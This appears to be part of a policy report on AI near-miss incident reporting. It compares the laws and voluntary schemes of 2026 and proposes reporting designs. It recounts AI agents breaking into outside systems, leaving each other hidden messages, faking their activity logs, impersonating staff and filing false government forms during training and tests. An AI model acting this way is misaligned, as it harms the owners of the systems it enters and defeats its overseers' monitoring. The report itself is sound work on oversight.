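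Sagan found more support for the pessimistic theory. People may be blamed for errors they report, so they leave them out or describe them in a way that protects their unit. Senior officers then receive a record that makes the organisation look safer than it is, and secrecy prevents other units from learning even from honest reports. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (2016) reproduces his conclusion that these problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

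Sandia's history supports him on both blame and secrecy. Its engineers designed sensors that would let a weapon finish arming only when it was in flight, and described them to the military as "goofproofers". Air Force officers took this as an accusation and replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1959 a Sandia physicist, Carl Carlson, had to get accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it. He recommended that the Pentagon tell the Atomic Energy Commission about every accident and incident. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) writes that safety engineers and weapon handlers often still lacked the information they needed to make the weapons less dangerous.

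Sagan's theory does not easily explain the cases in which organisations did learn. NORAD tightened its procedures after its first round of test errors, so the second round, in March 1980, caused no alarm. Danish controllers made far more reports once the law protected them, which suggests that blame depends partly on rules that a parliament can change. NORAD fixed the faults but kept its old computers, and a defender of Sagan could call that repair superficial. But if every repair counts as superficial, the theory would be hard to disprove.

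Conflict can also produce plenty of learning but no change. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* presents a mathematical model of organisations whose members disagree about goals. Leaders who already have enough support for a change go ahead without gathering evidence they don't need, while those who lack support commission studies to win over their opponents and often fail. A long series of reports can therefore be a sign of deadlock, and the 1970s warhead studies look like an example. The study of alternatives to MIC at Institute resembles the opposite case, since Bayer made its decision more than a year before the study was ready.

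### The near misses missing from the table

Every near miss in the table led to a disaster, a change or both. The table may be missing events that led to neither, because investigators and journalists have little reason to write about them. Blair notes that one document Schlosser obtained lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, and that the full record is still secret. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation thinks many false alarms and accidents probably remain unknown because people wanted to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation.

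The missing cases could badly distort the comparison. Suppose an industry has 100 near misses and fixes the cause of ten. All ten repairs leave documents, but only five of the other 90 near misses do. A historian would find 15 cases and conclude that two-thirds of near misses lead to reform, when the true figure is a tenth. The error can also go the other way, as when a mechanic replaces a worn part the same afternoon and nobody records the repair.

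Searches made after a disaster, as at Texas City, add another bias because they miss similar warnings that people ignored without consequences. This makes ignored warnings look more predictive than they are.

Some conclusions survive these problems because one well-documented case is enough to establish them, whatever undiscovered cases might show. Engineers made warheads safer in secret, so reform does not require publicity. At Washington, a full record was not enough to bring reform. NORAD's repairs show that reform does not always have to wait for a disaster.

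The experimental findings also hold, because the researchers decided who would read about a near miss and did not depend on anyone reporting one. The airline study is in between, because it did not pick out famous cases but could include only events that somebody recorded.

The table cannot show how often near misses lead to reform or which explanation matters most, so the importance of an official with the power and duty to act is still a hypothesis. A fair test would start with a set of near misses or hazards chosen before anyone knew the outcome. NASA's first quarter of aviation alerts comes close to this. The organisations that received the alerts were soon acting on 54% of them, mostly without a disaster to force action. But NASA had selected those hazards from a much larger number of reports, and there was no comparison group of similar hazards that it had told nobody about.

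## Which AI near misses current reporting rules cover

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain safety incidents to the state. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials decided the event did not qualify. New York, the European Union and the White House have also made rules or demands, and a group of technology companies has proposed a voluntary scheme. These rules and proposals differ mainly in whether an event has to cause harm to qualify.

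### What California requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
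- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- the developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring.

The first three all require harm. Under the first, the theft of an entire model creates no duty to report if nobody gets hurt. The second is stricter because the harm must come from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

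Only the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, can include a near miss. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose a model switches off a monitor during training and fakes a log to hide this, and staff catch it within the hour. The developer must report the event if it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. If the same model breaks into a hospital's computers without deceiving its developer and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report it.

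If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries could mention near misses, but the law does not require that.

The public will see very little of this, because the reporting section of the law, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, exempts incident reports from public records requests. The office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised totals, the first due on 1 January 2027. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports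 but doesn't have to review those from the public.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The first three kinds of incident did not apply because nobody was known to have been hurt and nothing suggested losses anywhere near $1 billion.

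The fourth kind is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception meant to get around monitoring.

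METR's findings came out on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke. Officials could still have decided that agents searching for test answers did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A spokesperson for the office defended the outcome more generally, telling Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to require AI companies to report every security breach.

An earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, had a wider definition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in certain ways, one of which was a model acting on its own without a user's request. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He may be right, although OpenAI could have argued that a search for test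 answers did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm.

Before passing SB 53, legislators also weakened its requirement to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (September 2025).

### Arguments over the threshold

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. In its log search, Anthropic narrowed 9.2 million flagged transcripts down to four break-ins. If companies had to report every flag, a state office could not realistically find those four. Death and injury are also relatively easy to establish, whereas people can keep arguing about what might have happened. That matters to a company that could be fined up to $1 million for guessing wrong.

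Another defence of the threshold is that the state should learn more before it adds requirements. *Trust, but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (unrelated to the biosafety paper of the same name), warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. But this argument also counts against the threshold, because the 2026 break-ins are some of the best evidence about how AI agents escape control, and the law did not require companies to give that evidence to the state. The report also calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

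Secrecy makes SB 53 hard to evaluate. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first annual report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether companies had no dangerous events, had events below the threshold, or failed to report. In July, KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it, a question nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

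The arguments for a high threshold justify leaving out routine anomalies, but they are much weaker for a break-in at another company, which is rare and fairly easy to define. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to cover such conduct during training and testing.

### New York: the same definition, a shorter deadline

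New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required companies to report events that had only the potential to cause serious harm, as San Francisco Public Press noted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, changed the requirement and lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, in almost identical words. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies had no duty to report under it in December 2026.

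Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are exempt from public disclosure. The office will publish nothing until 2028, when it must start producing anonymised annual reports for the governor and legislative leaders. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

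If events like the Medicare portal break-in counted, New York's deadline for reporting it would have expired by 15 August and California's by 27 August, counting from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had recorded the break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia two weeks after the later deadline. But both laws require reports to state officials and do not require the developer to tell the victim. Both deadlines also start running only once the company knows something about the event, so a company can leave its logs unread for months without missing either one.

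The New York office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it ask about near misses without a new law, though only for frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that a threshold based on computing power is a poor indicator of what an agent can do or where people use it. They add that developers who release a model for anyone to download often cannot see what goes wrong afterwards, so other companies that use the model would need to report too.

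### The European Union: a notification, but no outside investigation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A near miss with none of these results would not meet the definition. A code of practice adds detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply.

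OpenAI nevertheless notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI. This does not prove that the law required it to, since a cautious company may report an event voluntarily. GovAI criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after a report, or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

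### Washington: a demand and some voluntary guidance

No general federal law requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the more general rules that sometimes apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal information leaks. Neither rule would cover a near miss that costs investors nothing and exposes no personal data.

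On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) The Force told Anthropic to be transparent with "the entities involved and the public". Its full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, does not define an incident, set a deadline in days, name an official to whom other companies should report, or specify a penalty. In support, the Force cited an agreement that leading AI companies had signed with President Trump. He has called the agreement "morally binding", which does not suggest a court could enforce it.

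The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

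The clearest treatment of near misses is in voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the federal standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. An agent causes a "control incident" when it takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer explains that the definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

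This definition depends on what the agent did, so applying it does not require deciding whether the Hugging Face intrusion was harmful enough. But "uninstructed" excludes anything an operator or attacker told the agent to do. For example, if a user tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack, that is not a control incident, however dangerous the result.

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. One bill would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm. Neither had become law by December 2026. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so companies there do not yet have a new reporting duty.

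### SAFE: an industry scheme modelled on aviation

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a voluntary, confidential system for collecting reports of AI security incidents and near misses, looking for recurring failures, and publishing advice.

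Members would report certain near misses, as well as cases where an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it should not be there. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes a rule from the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would therefore still have to report such an event if its model believed its surroundings were simulated, a belief that featured heavily in Anthropic's first account of its break-ins.

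| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Describe what it has fixed |

Unlike the two state laws, SAFE would therefore put the victim first. If the four-day reporting period had started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in, its report would have been due by 18 August.

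The alliance says it based the idea on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but according to Axios, the draft has no formal equivalent of the legal protection that makes pilots willing to report. Hoefer warns that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when, and a promise of confidentiality may not keep the report out of court. The alliance is relying on the existing habit of information sharing in cybersecurity.

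The comparison is loose in other ways. An Nvidia executive likened an agent's logs to a flight recorder that experts could examine after an accident. Such an examination is closer to the NTSB's work than to NASA's system, which depends on what people choose to write and does not protect reports of accidents. NASA also accepts reports from individual pilots and mechanics, while SAFE's duties would fall mainly on organisations, so an engineer whose employer decided to stay silent might have nowhere to file a report. When NASA finds a hazard, it can alert a regulator with the power to order a repair, whereas government agencies would attend SAFE only as "non-controlling observers".

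SAFE's most immediate problem is who would take part. When the draft appeared, Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the best-known break-ins, were not members of the alliance.

### Four events under six sets of rules

The table applies each set of rules to four cases: the Hugging Face intrusion, a break-in that the victim did not notice (like those Anthropic found in its logs), the false visa applications, and an attempt at misuse that a safeguard stopped. Apart from California's decision on Hugging Face and OpenAI's notification to the EU, the answers are interpretations of the rules' wording that no court or regulator has tested.

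| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion | Unnoticed break-in | False government form | Blocked misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | Only if the deception clause applies | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Only if the deception clause applies | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | OpenAI notified the authorities | Only if serious harm followed | Probably not | No |
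| White House demand | Announced, with no stated penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Federal guidance | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAFE | Proposed, voluntary | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The legally binding rules cover the fewest near misses, and the rules that cover the most are voluntary or have no stated penalty. The false form is a difficult case under SAFE because the model used a public website, so it may not have accessed a system without authorisation.

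None of the six clearly covers blocked misuse. If someone spent weeks trying to get a chatbot to help make a biological weapon and a filter stopped the last attempt, California law would not require the developer to disclose it. Even successful misuse may not have to be disclosed. If someone used a chatbot to plan a shooting on the scale of Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died, it would not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the developer would not have lost control of the model and the death toll would be far below the law's threshold of more than 50.

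## How to design AI incident reporting that captures near misses

Most of the AI near misses of 2026 fell outside the binding rules, and researchers have proposed several ways to include such events. Wei and Heim offer a framework that divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what kinds of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what the recipient does next. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase proposed combining three channels: compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, including journalists and watchdogs. They also wanted an independent agency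 to investigate significant incidents.

The seven recommendations that GovAI published in September 2026 deal most directly with near misses. The table pairs each recommendation with an event or gap from 2026. Most of the pairings are not GovAI's own.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it would address |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify |
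| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-ins happened during training and tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Anthropic largely withdrew its own first explanation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know whose model had broken in |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Researchers had to rebuild the wiki episode from the site's edit history |
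| Test a "safe harbor" for early, candid reports | The industry's SAFE plan has no equivalent of pilots' legal protection |
| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board in May, and agents still used it during the July attack |

### What triggers a report

The number of safeguards left when an event stopped is a better trigger for a report than the harm done. For an AI agent, the safeguards might be its instructions, a block on internet access, a monitor that reads its reasoning, and a person who approves risky actions.

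| Safeguards left | What the developer sends |
|---|---|
| Two or more | A line in a quarterly count |
| One | A short report within 30 days |
| None, or the agent entered someone else's system | A first report within 72 hours and a full one within 30 days |

A rule for reporting near misses should count only the developer's own safeguards. A spam filter stopped Claude's false murder tip, but Anthropic did not build the filter and had no reason to rely on it. Under this rule, no safeguard was left, so Anthropic would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of finding the tip.

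The weakness of this trigger is that the developer counts its own safeguards and may include some that would have failed. Wei and Heim describe how car makers exploited unclear rules about reporting defects. One denied that a problem affected safety, then recalled vehicles because of it. Even the EU's harm-based definition has produced disagreement. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the Hugging Face intrusion as reportable, while *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the Act's definition arguably leaves it out.

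Two additions would leave less room for argument. First, a safeguard should count only if someone has tested it against that kind of event and it would not fail for the same reason the earlier ones did. Second, a short list of events, such as an agent faking its own log or copying its model's weights to another computer, should require a full report whatever the count. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to score the severity of near misses but leave a common scoring method to future work.

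Companies sometimes run tests designed to make an AI agent behave badly, and they shouldn't have to report every time it does. That exemption should end once the agent acts outside the test, whatever the test was for.

### Compulsory or voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum opposes broad mandatory reporting and prefers voluntary sharing for near misses. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum cites the risk of overload and argues that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports impossible to compare. It also warns that companies would share fewer warnings with each other if doing so could create a duty to report them to the government.

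The Forum's members have a reason to oppose a mandate, since they would bear its cost, but the last argument is still sound. The remedy is to make the event itself trigger the duty to report, because a company that had to report a break-in anyway would gain nothing by hiding it from its competitors.

Voluntary disclosure had a mixed record in 2026, but two small organisations set a good example. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts on the same day in November,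 though no rule required them to. Neely concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open, and suggests that each was disciplined by knowing the other would publish.

Experience in both AI and healthcare counts against relying on goodwill to get incidents reported. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In healthcare, Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

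The Forum says its members' private sharing led to concrete safety improvements in the first year, but its brief does not describe them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how companies used the agreement are unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the agreement works well enough to replace a mandate.

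A narrow mandate would address much of the Forum's objection. Developers would have to report the events in the bottom two rows of the table above and give a count of the rest. They could share details of lesser near misses voluntarily.

### Sorting 40,000 flags

Suppose a developer carries out 20 million agent runs in a quarter, and its monitors flag 40,000 of them. At three minutes per flag, a first check of them all takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, though an AI reviewer can do much of it. Reviewers dismiss 36,000 flags as false alarms, such as one raised when an agent wrote about hacking for a user studying for a security exam. They sort the other 4,000 by type and by how many safeguards remained.

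| Type of event | Runs | Out of | Two or more left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to leave a sealed test | 3,600 | 8 million sealed runs | 3,570 | 28 | 2 |
| Used a password nobody gave it | 340 | 2 million runs with passwords in reach | 310 | 27 | 3 |
| Hid or altered its record | 48 | 20 million runs | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Acted on an outside system without instruction | 12 | 4 million runs with internet access | 0 | 8 | 4 |
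| Total | 4,000 | | 3,910 | 78 | 12 |

Each type needs its own denominator, which should count only the runs where that type could have happened. An agent without an internet connection can't misuse one, so dividing the 12 outside actions by all 20 million runs would make the rate look five times lower than it is.

Many runs share a cause, so one report can cover several. Suppose 13 faults caused the 90 runs that had at most one safeguard left, and four of those faults caused runs with no safeguards left. The regulator would then receive four full reports, nine short ones and the table, instead of 40,000 flags. Each report should give the number of runs it covers, or a company could present a hundred failures as one.

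The recipient then has to sort reports from several companies. *Trust, but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, lists how to do this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The design of the form can make sorting easier. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cut duplicate questions from its incident form so that analysts could set priorities and spot attacks that might be linked.

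### Who reports, and to whom

Whoever runs an AI agent should have to report incidents, as well as whoever built it. In the Gemini and Trajectory cases, outside firms were running the tests. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a self-spreading program that in this case adapts its strategy from one device to the next. No AI company's log would record an attack like that, so a reporting system also has to take reports from victims and users.

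The public rarely reports problems to regulators. Wei and Heim cite a European survey of consumers with product problems, in which 81% told the shop or service provider and only 10% told a government agency. AI companies should therefore have to send regulators the near-miss reports they receive.

Who should receive reports depends on whether the aim is to learn or to punish. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because people do not volunteer mistakes to an agency that can fine them. They add that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make it look bad. NASA avoided both problems in aviation, but few railways joined its similar scheme for rail, so a trusted recipient isn't enough. A few companies build the most capable AI models, so if one of them did not take part, it would leave a large gap in the reports.

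It would be sensible to send compulsory reports to a regulator and voluntary ones to a body that cannot punish anyone. An opinion article in Independent Australia suggests that Australia's AI Safety Institute keep a register of near misses while existing regulators set thresholds for their own fields. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises governments to begin with security incidents, which they already know how to collect and which cause fewer political fights. That would be easier to start but might leave out the false visa applications, which involved no break-in.

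A single form can serve several recipients. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies together have at least 45 reporting requirements. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a tool that turns one submission into a report for every affected developer, security body and database. It has six required questions and up to 30 optional ones. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

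### What protection a reporter gets

McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue based on media reports, thinks liability is the main reason companies do not share incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but the drop in Danish reports after disclosure began also suggests that people report less when their reports can be disclosed.

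Protecting those who report an incident from penalties does the least harm when the incident is a near miss, because usually nobody has a loss to recover. The danger is that a company, unlike a pilot who misreads a chart, can choose to run a test without a monitor to save time, then report the result and escape the penalty.

The law could protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Regulators and plaintiffs could not use the report as evidence, but they could still use the logs, and victims could still sue over any harm. A company would lose the protection if its report was late or false, or if it reported a fault it had already claimed to have repaired. It would still face a fine for not reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly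 because firms became more careful. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense here because nobody has tested this arrangement with AI developers.

Employees need separate protection. An engineer should be able to report a near miss in confidence without the employer's permission, so that it can still be reported if the company decides to stay silent.

### Which logs to keep, and for how long

Nobody could have found most of the 2026 break-ins without the logs. Companies should keep logs of each agent's instructions, its written reasoning, every action and reply, the model version, the network settings and any alerts. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance also calls for logs that resist tampering. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, so the master copy has to be stored where agents cannot write to it.

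Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, judges a log by whether anyone can use it when an attack happens. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection as future work in November, so companies have no settled standard to follow.

Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, and a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have missed it. A minimum retention period of two years would leave a wide margin and let companies search old runs again with better monitors.

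Storage is a weak objection to keeping text transcripts. If a transcript averages a megabyte, or about a million characters, the 481 million that Anthropic searched would take up 481 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen large hard drives. Privacy is a stronger objection, because conversations with users contain medical, legal and family matters. The two-year rule could apply to training, tests and internal use, which involve little private information about outsiders. For conversations with the public, companies could keep only the flagged ones for two years.

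### Who investigates

A company knows its own systems best and can start investigating within hours, but it also has the most to lose. Commissioning an outside evaluator, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with METR, is an improvement, although the company still decides what the evaluator may see and for how long.

Dixon and Frase prefer an independent board that looks for root causes, like those in transport. Wei and Heim note that the US National Transportation Safety Board has no power to regulate and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in investigations, which makes participants more willing to cooperate. An AI board would also need secure access to the model so that it could rerun an event and see how often it recurs.

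Such a board could handle only a few cases a year. In the example above, it might take the four faults that left no working safeguard and leave the other nine to the developer. The Forum is right that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, so a government that cannot staff a board should start with a smaller mandate. Existing authorities can also investigate. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened its own inquiry.

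### What becomes public, and when

It is hard to report an incident both quickly and accurately. OpenAI apologised to Australia for waiting until it had finished its internal investigation of the Medicare break-in to share its first findings. Anthropic published quickly but got the explanation wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause.

Reporting in stages avoids most of this conflict. The company should notify victims as soon as it can identify them. The 72-hour report should contain facts, such as what the agent did and whether it has stopped, and leave the explanation for the 30-day report. The regulator could then publish a version without victims' names or details that would help an attacker, along with each company's quarterly counts.

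Each published report should give the dates when the event happened, when the company found it and when the victim learned of it. Readers could then see if a company reports promptly but searches slowly. Companies also need a deadline for checking their logs. Suppose OpenAI had been required to scan every run within 30 days and to tell victims within 72 hours of finding a problem. If the scan had caught the Medicare break-in of 19 June, Services Australia would have heard by 22 July, 50 days earlier than it did.

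### Who checks the repair

GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan a repair and having someone follow up. Whoever accepts the repair should work for a different organisation from the people who made it, and should be able to keep the activity suspended until the repair works. The public version of each report can include the repair, its deadline and whether it is finished.

Some AI repairs are unusually easy to test because investigators can replay the event. They need many reruns, since a repaired agent that still fails 1% of the time would pass a single rerun 99% of the time. It would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the 300th power). After 300 good reruns, investigators can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, at least in reruns that the agent does not recognise as a test.

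### A separate channel for misuse

Misuse needs different handling because someone is trying to get past the safeguards and may read the reports. Wei and Heim similarly say that sharing details of a safety hazard is essential for learning, but that sharing details of security weaknesses, and perhaps of misuse, carries risks.

The public should get counts. This invented half-year report comes from a chatbot with 500 million active accounts.

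| Type of misuse | Blocked | Failed, though nobody stopped it | Apparently succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 41,000 accounts | 2,300 | 900 |
| Hacking | 6,200 | 310 | 45 |
| Violence against people | 1,900 | 12 | Fewer than 10 |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 260 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |

A company that merged the first two columns would claim to have blocked 43,300 fraudsters, including 2,300 who got past its safeguards. The second and third columns will always be too low, because the company learns of those cases only through later searches or tips. The report should also say when the company changed its filters.

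Developers should tell a restricted body which method nearly worked, which filter failed, and which other models might have the same weakness. The Forum's members already exchange some of this information and could continue to do so, but an association of AI companies is poorly placed to audit its own members. A public agency with security-cleared staff should therefore hold the full record and warn developers outside the Forum. The agency would not normally need users' names.

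Companies should report urgent threats to particular people directly to the police, but only after a trained person has read the conversation, because even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent users. The restricted body could then examine a random sample, with names removed, of users the company had banned but not referred. A company that relaxed its referral criteria would have to recheck earlier bans, such as the one in the Tumbler Ridge case. More strangers would read private conversations under this system, which is a reason to keep the sample small.

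### Testing whether the system works

A quarter with no reports could mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. To help tell which, companies should search their old logs again at least once a year, with newer monitors and a different method each time.

An independent auditor can also sample the flags that the company dismissed. In the example with 40,000 flags, suppose the auditor rereads 1,000 of the 36,000 dismissed flags and finds five real events. That rate of 0.5% suggests about 180 real events among all the dismissed flags.

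Sampling works much less well on the 19.96 million runs that no monitor flagged. If the auditor reads 3,000 at random and finds nothing, the arithmetic used for the reruns gives an upper limit of about one event in 1,000 runs, so there could still be nearly 20,000 missed events. To be equally confident that there were fewer than 100, the auditor would have to read about 600,000 runs. Concentrating on runs with internet access makes more sense, because a missed event there could do the most damage.

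Planted events measure detection more directly. The auditor hides 50 altered copies of real near misses in the logs without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find 40, their detection rate is about 80%. Since they reported 12 runs with no safeguard left, the true number is probably about 15. With only 50 planted events, the real detection rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, which would put the true number between 13 and 18. The estimate also assumes that the planted events are as hard to find as the real ones, but an unfamiliar kind of failure would probably be harder to find.

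The test should cover reporting as well as detection. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that include reporting, and a planted event could be reported all the way to the regulator and a victim's emergency contact. OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal sat in a general inbox for about a day and a half, a delay that a drill could have revealed in advance. Regulators should publish each company's detection rate beside its count of near misses, so that the company that searches hardest doesn't look the most dangerous.

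### A sample report

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) argue that voluntary and public reports should also draw on the contents they set out for compulsory ones. The invented report below covers one of the four serious faults in the sorting example. Six answers are due within 72 hours, but the cause can be given later.

| Due | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | What happened? | In a test of invoice processing, an agent found a supplier's real website and submitted a payment of $16,000. It did this in three runs. All three payments failed |
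| 72 hours | When? | Happened 3–4 March 2027. Found 19 March. Supplier told 20 March. Regulator told 21 March |
| 72 hours | Who was affected? | One supplier. No money moved |
| 72 hours | What type of event? | Acted on an outside system without instruction |
| 72 hours | Which safeguards were left? | None. The agent ignored its instructions, the internet block was open, the monitor was off, and the approval step covered only the practice site. The payments failed because the card numbers in the test data were invented |
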